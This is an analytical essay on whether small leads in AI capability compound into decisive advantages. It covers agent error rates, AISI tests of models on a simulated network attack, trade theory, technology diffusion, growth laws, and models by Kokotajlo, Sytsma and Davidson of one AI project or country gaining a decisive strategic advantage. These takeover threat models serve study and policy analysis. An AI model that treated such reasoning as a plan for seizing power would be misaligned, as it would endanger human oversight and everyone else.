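Clustered errors can make a long task easier to complete if the average error rate per step stays the same, because more of the errors fall in runs that have already failed and more runs have none. A long task becomes harder when an early mistake causes additional errors and also prevents the agent from repairing the damage.

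*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models, with average success rates of 76.3 per cent on short tasks, 59.8 on medium ones, 50.5 on long ones and 52.1 on very long ones. It attributes the early drop to errors that lead to further errors. But success did not fall between long and very long tasks, and longer tasks may also differ from shorter ones in difficulty.

When tasks differ in difficulty, an agent can seem to become more reliable as it works, even though the risk of failure at each step of any given task stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each step of a hard task and a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of an easy one. With equal numbers of both, the average risk at the first step is 2.75 per cent. After 50 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the average risk among the tasks still running is 0.9 per cent.

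*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) applies this objection to time horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. In 2026 he withdrew the suggestion, because later analyses seemed to show the risk falling as a task goes on. According to the paper, success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show how the risk changes within a task. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to measure that change.

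When mistakes do little harm, extra time on a long task can lead to saturation instead of compounding errors. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 research and engineering tasks in which an agent keeps its best solution so far, so a bad attempt can't lower its score. Between the first and last intervals measured, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving fell from 83 to 48 per cent.

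### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

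Mythos Preview had a much smaller advantage on separate exercises. It completed over 85 per cent of those at "apprentice" level, a rate that UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* describes as broadly comparable to its rivals'.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30 per cent chance of finishing would require 96.3 per cent reliability per step, and a 60 per cent chance would require 98.4 per cent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then double the number of completed attacks.

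Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten. The network also had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the scores do not show how often either model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Meanwhile, AISI's separate exercises were becoming too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded almost every time on the longest ones, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. It could calculate a time horizon only because it had limited how much text each model could process.

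### Slow convergence and prizes for rank

Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time even on a meek metric. In their time-horizon example, the two models are nearly equal on one-hour tasks after ten years. With the same constants, the leader succeeds on 98 per cent of tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours), and the fixed-budget model succeeds on 31 per cent. That gap will eventually close too, but the leader may have used its advantage long before then.

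Catching up also depends on progress that both developers share. A leader that keeps its best algorithms secret can slow its rival, though the rival still converges on bounded metrics as long as some shared progress continues. But the leader can't increase its spending forever. A budget that starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year would pass $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy, within 20 years.

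Fogelson and colleagues point out that when rewards depend on rank, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader may keep winning even as its margin approaches zero. How reliably it wins depends on how noisy the government's test is. Suppose two models answer 99.9 and 99.8 per cent of questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, the better model comes first about 61 per cent of the time, ties 21 per cent of the time and loses 18 per cent of the time. On a test of 100,000 questions, it almost always comes first.

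## Trade, diffusion and bottlenecks

A contestant that is better than its rival at everything can still gain by trading with it. David Ricardo explained why in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, Portugal needs the labour of 80 men for a year to make a certain amount of wine and 90 men to make a certain amount of cloth. To make the same amounts, England needs 120 men for the wine and 100 for the cloth. If they swap the wine for the cloth, Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets its wine for the labour of 100 instead of 120.

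### Comparative advantage

A party has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner would. Suppose A can make 10 tools or 10 meals an hour, while B can make 1 tool or 5 meals. A gives up one meal for each tool it makes, and B gives up five. A therefore has a comparative advantage in tools and B has one in meals, even though A makes meals twice as fast.

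Suppose B wants 5 tools. B would need 5 hours to make them, and could cook 25 meals in that time. A would need half an hour, in which it could cook 5 meals. If A makes the tools for B, the two together have 20 more meals than if B makes them itself. If B gives A 2 meals per tool, or 10 in total, B ends up 15 meals better off and A ends up 5 better off.

At that price, A earns 20 meals for an hour of making tools and B earns 5 for an hour of cooking. A's hourly earnings are four times B's, which is between A's twofold edge in cooking and its tenfold edge in making tools. The ratio stays between those two edges at any price both would accept. Trade on these terms therefore doesn't amplify a small edge. If A were 5 per cent better at making tools and no better at cooking, it would earn at most 5 per cent more per hour than B.

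### What trade does not promise

The theorem doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. B benefits from buying a tool at any price below five meals, and A benefits from selling it at any price above one meal.

| Price of a tool, in meals | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

If many sellers as good as A compete to sell to B, they push the price down towards one meal and B gets nearly all the gain. If A is the only seller, it may be able to charge close to five meals. In *Of the Laws of Interchange Between Nations*, John Stuart Mill quotes an example in which Poland needs half as much labour as England to grow corn and two-thirds as much to make cloth. If Poland traded corn that took it 100 days' labour for cloth that took England 200, Poland would get the whole benefit, because England could have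 grown the same corn in 200 days.

Trade doesn't guarantee a living income. B can cook 50 meals in a ten-hour day, and cheaper tools don't change that. If B needs the equivalent of 60 meals a day to survive, it can starve even if it gains from every exchange.

B also needs resources to work with, and A may be able to outbid B for them. Ricardo thought that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, using capital and workers from England. He expected England to keep its cloth industry because owners feared losing control of their capital abroad and people disliked leaving home. Suppose B cooks in a rented kitchen, and A can add workers who are as productive as its present ones and cost less than 5 meals an hour each. Each new worker would cook 10 meals an hour in that kitchen, which leaves more than 5 for rent, so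 A can outbid B for the lease. This could happen in trade between humans and AI systems, because AI systems are easy to copy.

The theorem also does not show that the stronger party will prefer trade to seizure. If one tool trades for two meals, A gains 5 meals a day from trade. If A instead forces B to cook for ten hours a day and leaves it 20 meals to live on, A takes 30. Seizure then leaves A better off than trade unless guarding B uses up at least 25 meals a day.

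### When a partner's gain becomes a threat

A peaceful trading partner may later spend its profits on weapons. Political scientists therefore distinguish a state's *absolute gain*, meaning how much better off a deal makes it, from its *relative gain*, meaning how much more it gains than its partner. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mostly about absolute gains, while structural realists assumed that they care mostly about relative ones. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a simple game to argue that the difference comes from the constraints states face, not from what they want.

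The cost of war is one such constraint. Suppose A and B each have wealth of 100, and a trade deal would give A another 20 and B another 10. After the deal, they could fight a war in which the winner takes all the surviving wealth. Their chances of winning follow the ratio rule, with wealth as strength and a decisiveness of 10, so A would win 70 per cent of the time.

| Share of wealth that war destroys | A's average result from attacking after the deal | What A does | What B ends up with on average |
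|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | Attacks, since peace gives it 120 | 61 |
| 50% | 81 | Keeps the peace | 110 |

Without the deal, the two sides are equal, neither gains by attacking, and B keeps its 100. Because B wants only to be as rich as possible, it should accept the deal if war would destroy half of everything and refuse it if war would destroy only a tenth. In this example, B's best choice changes when war would destroy 26 per cent.

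E-IR, a website on international relations, makes the same general point that states have poor prospects for cooperation when their losses from fighting would be small, and better ones when those losses would be large enough to deter them. Powell (1996) adds that the probability of war depends on the mismatch between what each side has and what it could expect to win by force. In the example, A has 52 per cent of the wealth but a 70 per cent chance of victory. With a decisiveness of 1, A's chance would also be 52 per cent, so it would have nothing to gain from war, however small its losses.

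B can also ask for better terms. If the deal gives each side 15, they stay equal, and neither gains by attacking. Concern about relative gains may therefore change the terms of the trade instead of preventing it.

Having other trading partners further weakens a state's concern that a rival will gain more from a deal. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) finds that this concern can obstruct cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. One reason is that a state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others that accept.

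*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the debate more broadly, arguing that when two states divide a territory or agree on access to a market, a better share for one is always a worse share for the other, whatever benefits follow later. It also criticises using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat, to show that cooperation is worthwhile in the long run. If one side can eliminate the other, there may be no next round in which to punish it for cheating.

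### Why copying is cheaper than discovering

Diffusion reduces an edge by giving the weaker side some of what made the leader better. Imitators usually spend less than discoverers because they can skip most of the failed attempts. Suppose there are 20 plausible designs for a machine, only one works, and each costs 5 to test. A discoverer who tests them in random order spends 52.5 on average. A rival who finds out which design works spends 5. A rival who learns only that it is one of five particular designs spends 15 on average.

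But knowing the design may not be enough. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that users of a new technology often need new skills, and that cars required roads, filling stations and repair shops. If the rival has to spend 60 on training and equipment that the discoverer already had, copying is more expensive.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an early version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, assume that a production method becomes cheaper to adopt as the world's best technology moves further ahead of it. In their model's steady state, a country lags the leaders by a fixed length of time, which depends on its barriers to adoption.

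A constant delay limits the gap without closing it. If the leader's productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and a follower is five years behind, the leader stays about 10 per cent ahead. If the leader's productivity grows by 50 per cent a year, the same delay leaves it 7.6 times as productive. Diffusion also does nothing for a follower that the leader attacks before the five years are up. (Some models let the leader's growth depend on the size of its lead, which can outweigh diffusion.)

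### How long technologies take to spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. The earlier 2008 version of the paper reports that Japan and later the East Asian "Tigers" greatly shortened their adoption delays during their periods of rapid growth.

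Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average delay of 41 years. The delay ranged from 117 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. The internet took 6 years. But some newer technologies spread slowly, with solar power taking 56 years and electric cars 37.

The very short delays partly reflect when the data end. 4G networks began commercial service in 2009 and the data on them stop in 2023, so no country could show a delay of 40 years. The 4G average also covers only 32 countries.

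Countries that have adopted a technology may still use it much less than the leaders do. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. Their figure for 4G is 135 per cent, but it is based on the number of people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries converged in their use of a typical technology by 4 per cent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But countries ranked in much the same order across technologies, so a follower can catch up on each technology in turn and still be behind on the newest.

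### Invention and adoption

Using a technology widely may matter more than inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this explains why some states overtook others in past industrial revolutions. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can transform most parts of an economy.

Suppose a technology raises output by 50 per cent wherever firms use it. If the inventing country uses it in a fifth of its economy, total output rises by 10 per cent. If a rival copies it a few years later and uses it in three-fifths of its economy, the rival's output rises by 30 per cent.

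*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews, describes Ding's cases. Germany had outstanding chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across its industries. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy and contributed to its productivity boom in the 1990s.

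Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts it helps with prediction, because Ding offers no way to tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Wei and Solingen note that the countries best at adopting technology have not always become dominant powers, and ask whether ambition or war might cause adoption instead of following from it. Ding supplements his case studies with statistics on many countries, but there have been only three industrial revolutions, and several explanations could fit them.

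Armed forces can also invent something that others then use better. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly when it is expensive, has no commercial version, or disrupts how the force adopting it is organised.

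### Many small improvements or a few large ones

How much diffusion limits a leader also depends on how much a single discovery can add. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that capability comes mostly from a very large number of small improvements, found by many people and firms who rely heavily on one another's discoveries. He therefore thought it unlikely that one small AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

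Some arithmetic shows why the size of improvements matters. Suppose there are 200 improvements to find, each raising capability by 1 per cent. A finds 105 and B finds 95. If neither learns from the other, A is about 10 per cent more capable than B. If four-fifths of each side's discoveries leak to the other, A's lead falls to 2 per cent. But if A alone finds one improvement worth 100 of the small ones, and keeps it secret, it makes A 2.7 times as capable.

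When improvements are small, a party that keeps its own secret can fall far behind. If ten parties find 20 improvements each, and nine share theirs with one another while the tenth neither shares nor receives any, each of the nine becomes about five times as capable as the tenth.

Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights can matter far more than the usual small ones. His main example was humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar and whose lineages split only recently in evolutionary terms. Yet humans can do things that chimpanzees can't do at all. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. If they couldn't, Hanson's argument would be weaker even if most improvements were small.

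Hanson instead attributes much of the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which lets people copy and accumulate each other's discoveries. On that view, the gap between the species is large because discoveries spread better among humans, and a single human raised alone would have little of the advantage.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had a fairly simple design and learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, yet it beat earlier versions that had learned from such records. Hanson considered this weak evidence because a program that masters one game may not show how many separate improvements a broadly capable system needs.

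### How a bottleneck limits an edge

An improvement in one input does little for the final result if other inputs hold it back. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which Comin and Hobijn also use in their model. With two inputs, it might be

output = (input 1)^0.3 × (input 2)^0.7.

Each input's exponent is its share. Input 1 has a share of 0.3, so making it ten times better multiplies output by 10^0.3, or about 2. Input 1 would have to be about 2,150 times better to increase output tenfold. The share acts as an amplification exponent, so a 5 per cent edge in input 1 gives only about a 1.5 per cent edge in output.

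The limit is stricter when the inputs are strong complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a research project might need 30 days of analysis followed by 70 days of experiments. Making the analysis ten times faster shortens the project from 100 days to 73, so the laboratory finishes projects 1.37 times as fast. Even with instant analysis, the project would still take 70 days.

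| Relation between the inputs | Output when input 1 is 10 times better | When it is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | 3.7 times | 301 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.0 times | 7.9 times |
| Steps done one after the other | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| Fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry | No change | No change |

In each of the first three rows, a 1 per cent improvement in input 1 would at first add about 0.3 per cent to output. The rows differ greatly only after large improvements, so evidence about small improvements can't show how tight a bottleneck will eventually be.

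A bottleneck does not protect the slower competitor when the prize goes to whoever finishes first. If A's analysis is 5 per cent faster than B's and their experiments take equally long, A finishes in 98.6 days and B in 100, so A still gets the patent.

### Getting round a bottleneck

The leader can try to automate the slow step as well. If machines speed up tenfold both the analysis and 60 of the 70 days of experiments, the project takes 19 days, so the laboratory works 5.3 times as fast as before. The remaining 10 days of experiments then limit any further speedup. Estimates that treat today's slow steps as permanent can therefore be far too low, but anyone who assumes that every step will speed up has to explain how the last ones will.

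Money can also relieve a bottleneck. If A can run its experiments in two laboratories at once, they take 35 days instead of 70, and the whole project, including the faster analysis, takes 38 days. This doesn't work if each experiment depends on the result of the last, or if an experiment has to follow patients for ten years. When the supply of a scarce input can't grow quickly, A may have to outbid other users for it, in which case much of A's gain goes to the input's owner.

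A bottleneck delayed the productivity gains from computers for a long time. Drezner recalls the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the 1990s. Fink and colleagues note that firms often have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and faster computers don't remove that need.

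A bottleneck can even strengthen the leader if the leader controls it. If A buys the only laboratory that can run the experiments and refuses to let B use it, B can't finish the project, however good its analysis is.

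## Whether a lead grows or closes over time

A leader can use its lead to get further ahead. A laboratory with a better AI system can use it for research, and a richer country can build more factories. But the leader's rivals are also growing, so whether the gap widens depends on how each side's growth changes with its size.

### Three growth laws

A simple model makes growth proportional to size raised to a power, p:

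growth per unit of time = r × size^p.

The constant r measures how well a party turns its size into growth. Suppose A starts at 1.05 and B at 1.00, and r is 1 for both. The table shows A's size divided by B's.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 21 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.05 | – |

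When p is below 1, the larger party grows by a smaller percentage, so the ratio drifts towards 1. When p is 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays the same. When p is above 1, the larger party grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio rises faster and faster. With p at 2, A reaches 420 by time 0.95 while B reaches only 20, and the formula makes A infinite almost immediately afterwards. Nothing real becomes infinite, so p must eventually fall, but the gap may already be enormous by then.

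The biologist Eörs Szathmáry used growth laws like these to explain which self-copying molecules survive competition. When a new strand sticks to the strand it was copied from, neither can be copied again until they separate. If most strands are stuck in pairs, the number of free ones rises only with the square root of the total, so p is about 0.5 and many kinds of molecule can coexist. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi found that the number of coexisting variants depended on the molecules' sequences and on how quickly new building blocks arrived.

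A difference in r changes these results. Suppose A and B start level, but A's r is 5 per cent higher. If p is below 1, the ratio of their sizes settles at 1.05 raised to the amplification exponent, 1/(1 − p). A ends up 10 per cent larger when p is 0.5 and 63 per cent larger when p is 0.9. If p is 1, A's relative size grows without limit. If p is 2, the party with the larger product of r and starting size reaches runaway growth first. A molecule that copies itself faster can therefore lose if it starts with fewer copies. With half as many as its rival, it has to copy itself more than twice as fast to win.

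If A and B follow the same growth law with the same r, A's lead in time stays constant even when its lead in size changes. B reaches A's starting size after a short delay and then grows exactly as A did, so it stays behind by that delay. In the example, the delay is about 0.05 for all three values of p. With p at 2, A starts at 1.05 and B at 1.00, and near the end A is at 420 and B at 20.

### Kokotajlo's argument

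Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI progress is gradual. He assumed, following Paul Christiano, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, and still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. Many people who expect gradual progress think no single project could do this, because many projects would be advancing at once, as in the Industrial Revolution, and the others could combine against the front-runner.

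Kokotajlo argues from military history. He claims that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, a single warship of a new type could defeat entire fleets of the old type. A 30-year lead over everyone else would therefore have been enough to dominate the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is between 3 years and about 4 months. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and nobody can test how an army would have fared against one from another decade.

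He then argues that a project can build such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use published discoveries, but only the leader can use the ones it keeps secret. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries, project A keeps another 100 to itself and project B keeps 60. A can use 1,100 and B 1,060, although A made only a small fraction of the total.

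England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company could do better because it is smaller than an economy and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. He doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, and notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. The company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors already fund AI companies through years of losses.

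Rivals could respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive advantage. But a coalition of many governments would spread control more widely than a single company would, so his second point only partly answers the objection.

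In his scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which requires progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused how many ideas ahead a project is with how long its rivals need to catch up. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

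Suppose A has 300 more ideas than B, and B gains 100 a year, so A is three years ahead. Then progress speeds up tenfold. B now gains 1,000 ideas a year and A gains 1,020, including the same 900 public ideas. Two years later A's lead has grown to 340 ideas, but B would need only about four months to gain that many.

Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first stays three seconds ahead. Public discoveries that provide 90 per cent of the leader's progress are like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

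He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. He still believes the historical claim and thinks leads of a few months to three years are fairly common. He also suggests that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get far enough ahead, though he gives no calculation for that figure.

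Even with the correction, a constant lead in time can still be harmful. In Kokotajlo's model, a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, so p is 1 and a constant delay produces a constant ratio. If p were above 1 and each project relied on its own ideas, the same delay would produce a growing ratio, as in the example that ended at 420 to 20. The leader's prospects therefore depend on how much of its progress comes from its own work and how strongly that work speeds up the next round.

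One reader of Kokotajlo's correction argued that secrets would be easier to keep if technology sped up but spying, which relies on people, did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, but was unsure whether it outweighs the shrinking lead, measured in time.

### Sytsma's model

A single number for size leaves out how a technological lead becomes an economic one. At the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled competition between a leader and a follower over artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any work a person can. The model tracks three gaps between the two economies:

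- the technology gap, T, in how good their AI systems are;
- the deployment gap, D, in how much work they get from AI;
- the hardware gap, H, in the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The gaps affect themselves and one another through six feedbacks. The last column shows the range of strengths per year that Sytsma tried for each feedback.

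| Feedback | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Technology on itself, a | Below 0, the follower catches up by diffusion. Above 0, better AI speeds up the leader's AI research. | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Deployment on itself, d | The follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Hardware on itself, h | The follower builds its own capacity | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Deployment on technology, b | Using AI widely helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
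| Technology on deployment, c | Better AI spreads through more of the economy | 0 to 1 |
| Income on hardware, m | The leader invests its extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If both sides have all the hardware they need, the first two gaps change as follows:

rate of change of T = a × T + b × D

rate of change of D = c × T + d × D

If a is positive, a technological lead speeds up its own growth and the gaps widen. But they can also widen when a is negative. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing sustained it. T grows only if b × D is greater than 0.2 × T, and D grows only if c × T is greater than 0.2 × D. Both can be true at once only if b × c is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. In general, when a and d are negative, the gaps widen if

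b × c > a × d.

Sytsma describes a development flywheel in which the leader deploys its AI more widely, learns from doing so and improves the technology, which leads to still wider deployment. Once this loop improves the leader's technology faster than diffusion improves the follower's, the lead grows.

The result is very sensitive near the threshold. Suppose the leader starts 5 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, a and d are both −0.2, and investment quickly follows productivity. The leader's income starts at about 1.10 times the follower's.

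| b and c | Income ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 206 |

With both at 0.5, the ratio would be about 10^17, which no pair of economies could reach. The ratio gets this large because its logarithm grows exponentially in these equations. The equations are therefore more useful for showing whether a small gap will start to widen than for predicting its eventual size.

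### Hardware and investment

When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware gap determines how much it earns and learns from deployment. This slows the flywheel at first. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, and the gaps then widen if

b × m > a × (h + m),

where a and h + m are both negative. If a and h are −0.2 and m is 0.1, any b above 0.2 is enough. If m is 0.01, b would have to exceed 3.8, far outside the range that Sytsma considers possible. He equates an m of 0.1 with putting about 10 per cent of national income into AI infrastructure each year, and an m of 0.003 with roughly the present share. At anything close to current spending, this loop would therefore struggle to outrun diffusion.

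Slow investment in the rest of the economy delays the growth of the income gap. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment can't stop the gap from widening, because the technology and deployment gaps reinforce each other without that investment.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the value of each uncertain feedback uniformly at random from its range. The leader had a head start in technology, deployment and hardware for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and then the outside help faded. Investment adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

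| Head start | Investment | Gaps converge | Gaps widen, but income ratio stays below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

About a fifth of runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made a widening gap more likely to become extreme within 20 years. In runs where the gap widened but did not reach a hundredfold ratio, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

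Sytsma attributes 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, or 96 per cent, to runs in which a was positive, meaning that a technological lead directly sped up its own growth. On average they took about ten years to reach that size. Another 80 came from investing extra income in hardware, and only 2 from the development flywheel alone. The flywheel tends to use up the available hardware, after which further growth depends on investment.

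These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for a, so they can't be read as probabilities. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and technology reinforces itself when a is positive, which was the case in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the other 1,500, more than half of which converged. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a technological lead will reinforce itself should expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent.

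The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma took an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive imitation. If only a twentieth survived, the limit would be about 0.1. He acknowledges that the ranges for b and c also have no historical basis.

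He also notes that the follower might catch up faster as the gap grows, because it has more to copy. This would make convergence more common and would turn endless divergence into a large but finite gap. Suppose a 5 per cent lead in technology initially grows by 10 per cent a year in logarithmic terms, but catch-up strengthens with the gap, so that

rate of change of T = 0.1 × T − 0.05 × T².

The lead then stops growing when T reaches 2, with the leader's technology 7.4 times as good as the follower's. A gap that size could still be decisive in a war, but it is very different from one that grows forever.

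The model is also limited because it assumes that both sides can deploy AI reliably and keep control of it, that third countries don't form alliances, and that the two economies don't trade goods. Sytsma finds that a wide gap is still possible when AI can't perfectly replace human workers, but deployment contributes less to it while human labour remains important.

### Acting late

Sytsma tested two policies that the follower could start once the leader's income was five times its own. One, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's advanced chips and supply chains to slow both its research and its expansion. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Without these policies, the gap in the runs he used would have reached a hundredfold within 20 years.

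| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided when technology reinforced itself | Avoided when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

Where technology did not reinforce itself, denial by the follower could break the loop between income, hardware and learning. Where technology did reinforce itself, even strong denial usually delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year, though it prevented about a quarter of these gaps when the follower used it early enough.

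The low success rates may reflect the strength that Sytsma assigned to the policies more than the effectiveness of real ones. Medium denial subtracts 0.04 from a, and strong denial subtracts 0.06. Among runs where a is positive, all values up to 0.50 are equally likely, so these reductions make it negative in only 8 and 12 per cent of those runs. Those figures are close to the 6 and 12 per cent of hundredfold gaps that the policies prevented. A policy that reduced a by 0.2 would presumably do much better, but the model gives no evidence on whether any real policy could reduce it that much.

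### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma defines the leader's advantage in economic terms and leaves open whether it would bring political or military control. Davidson (2025) asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* whether economic growth could itself produce a decisive strategic advantage. He considers accelerating growth, trade, the spread of technology and resources in space, and describes how one country might come to produce more than 99 per cent of global output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

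A country that produces a quarter of the world's output keeps that share as long as every country grows at the same rate. If it grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent, it passes 99 per cent of world output in about 24 years. If its output doubles every year, it reaches that share in less than nine years.

Accelerating growth does not automatically favour the largest country. Suppose p is above 1 and r is the same everywhere. A country with a quarter of the world's output then pulls away from the others if each is smaller and grows separately. But if the others trade and share technology so freely that they grow as one economy, that economy is three times the country's size and pulls away from it. To outgrow them, the country needs a higher r, which a lead in AI might provide, or rivals that remain divided.

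Davidson, who published the essay through the research organisation Forethought, calls it speculative and tentative. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead. That omission matters because those countries would have years of warning, and the leader's military strength might lag well behind its output.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks technology would spread more slowly once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and a human spy could not join a company staffed by AI. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of months or years could then outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This assumes the nation could get enough chips and energy, which most countries have to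 import.

### Whether AI research feeds itself

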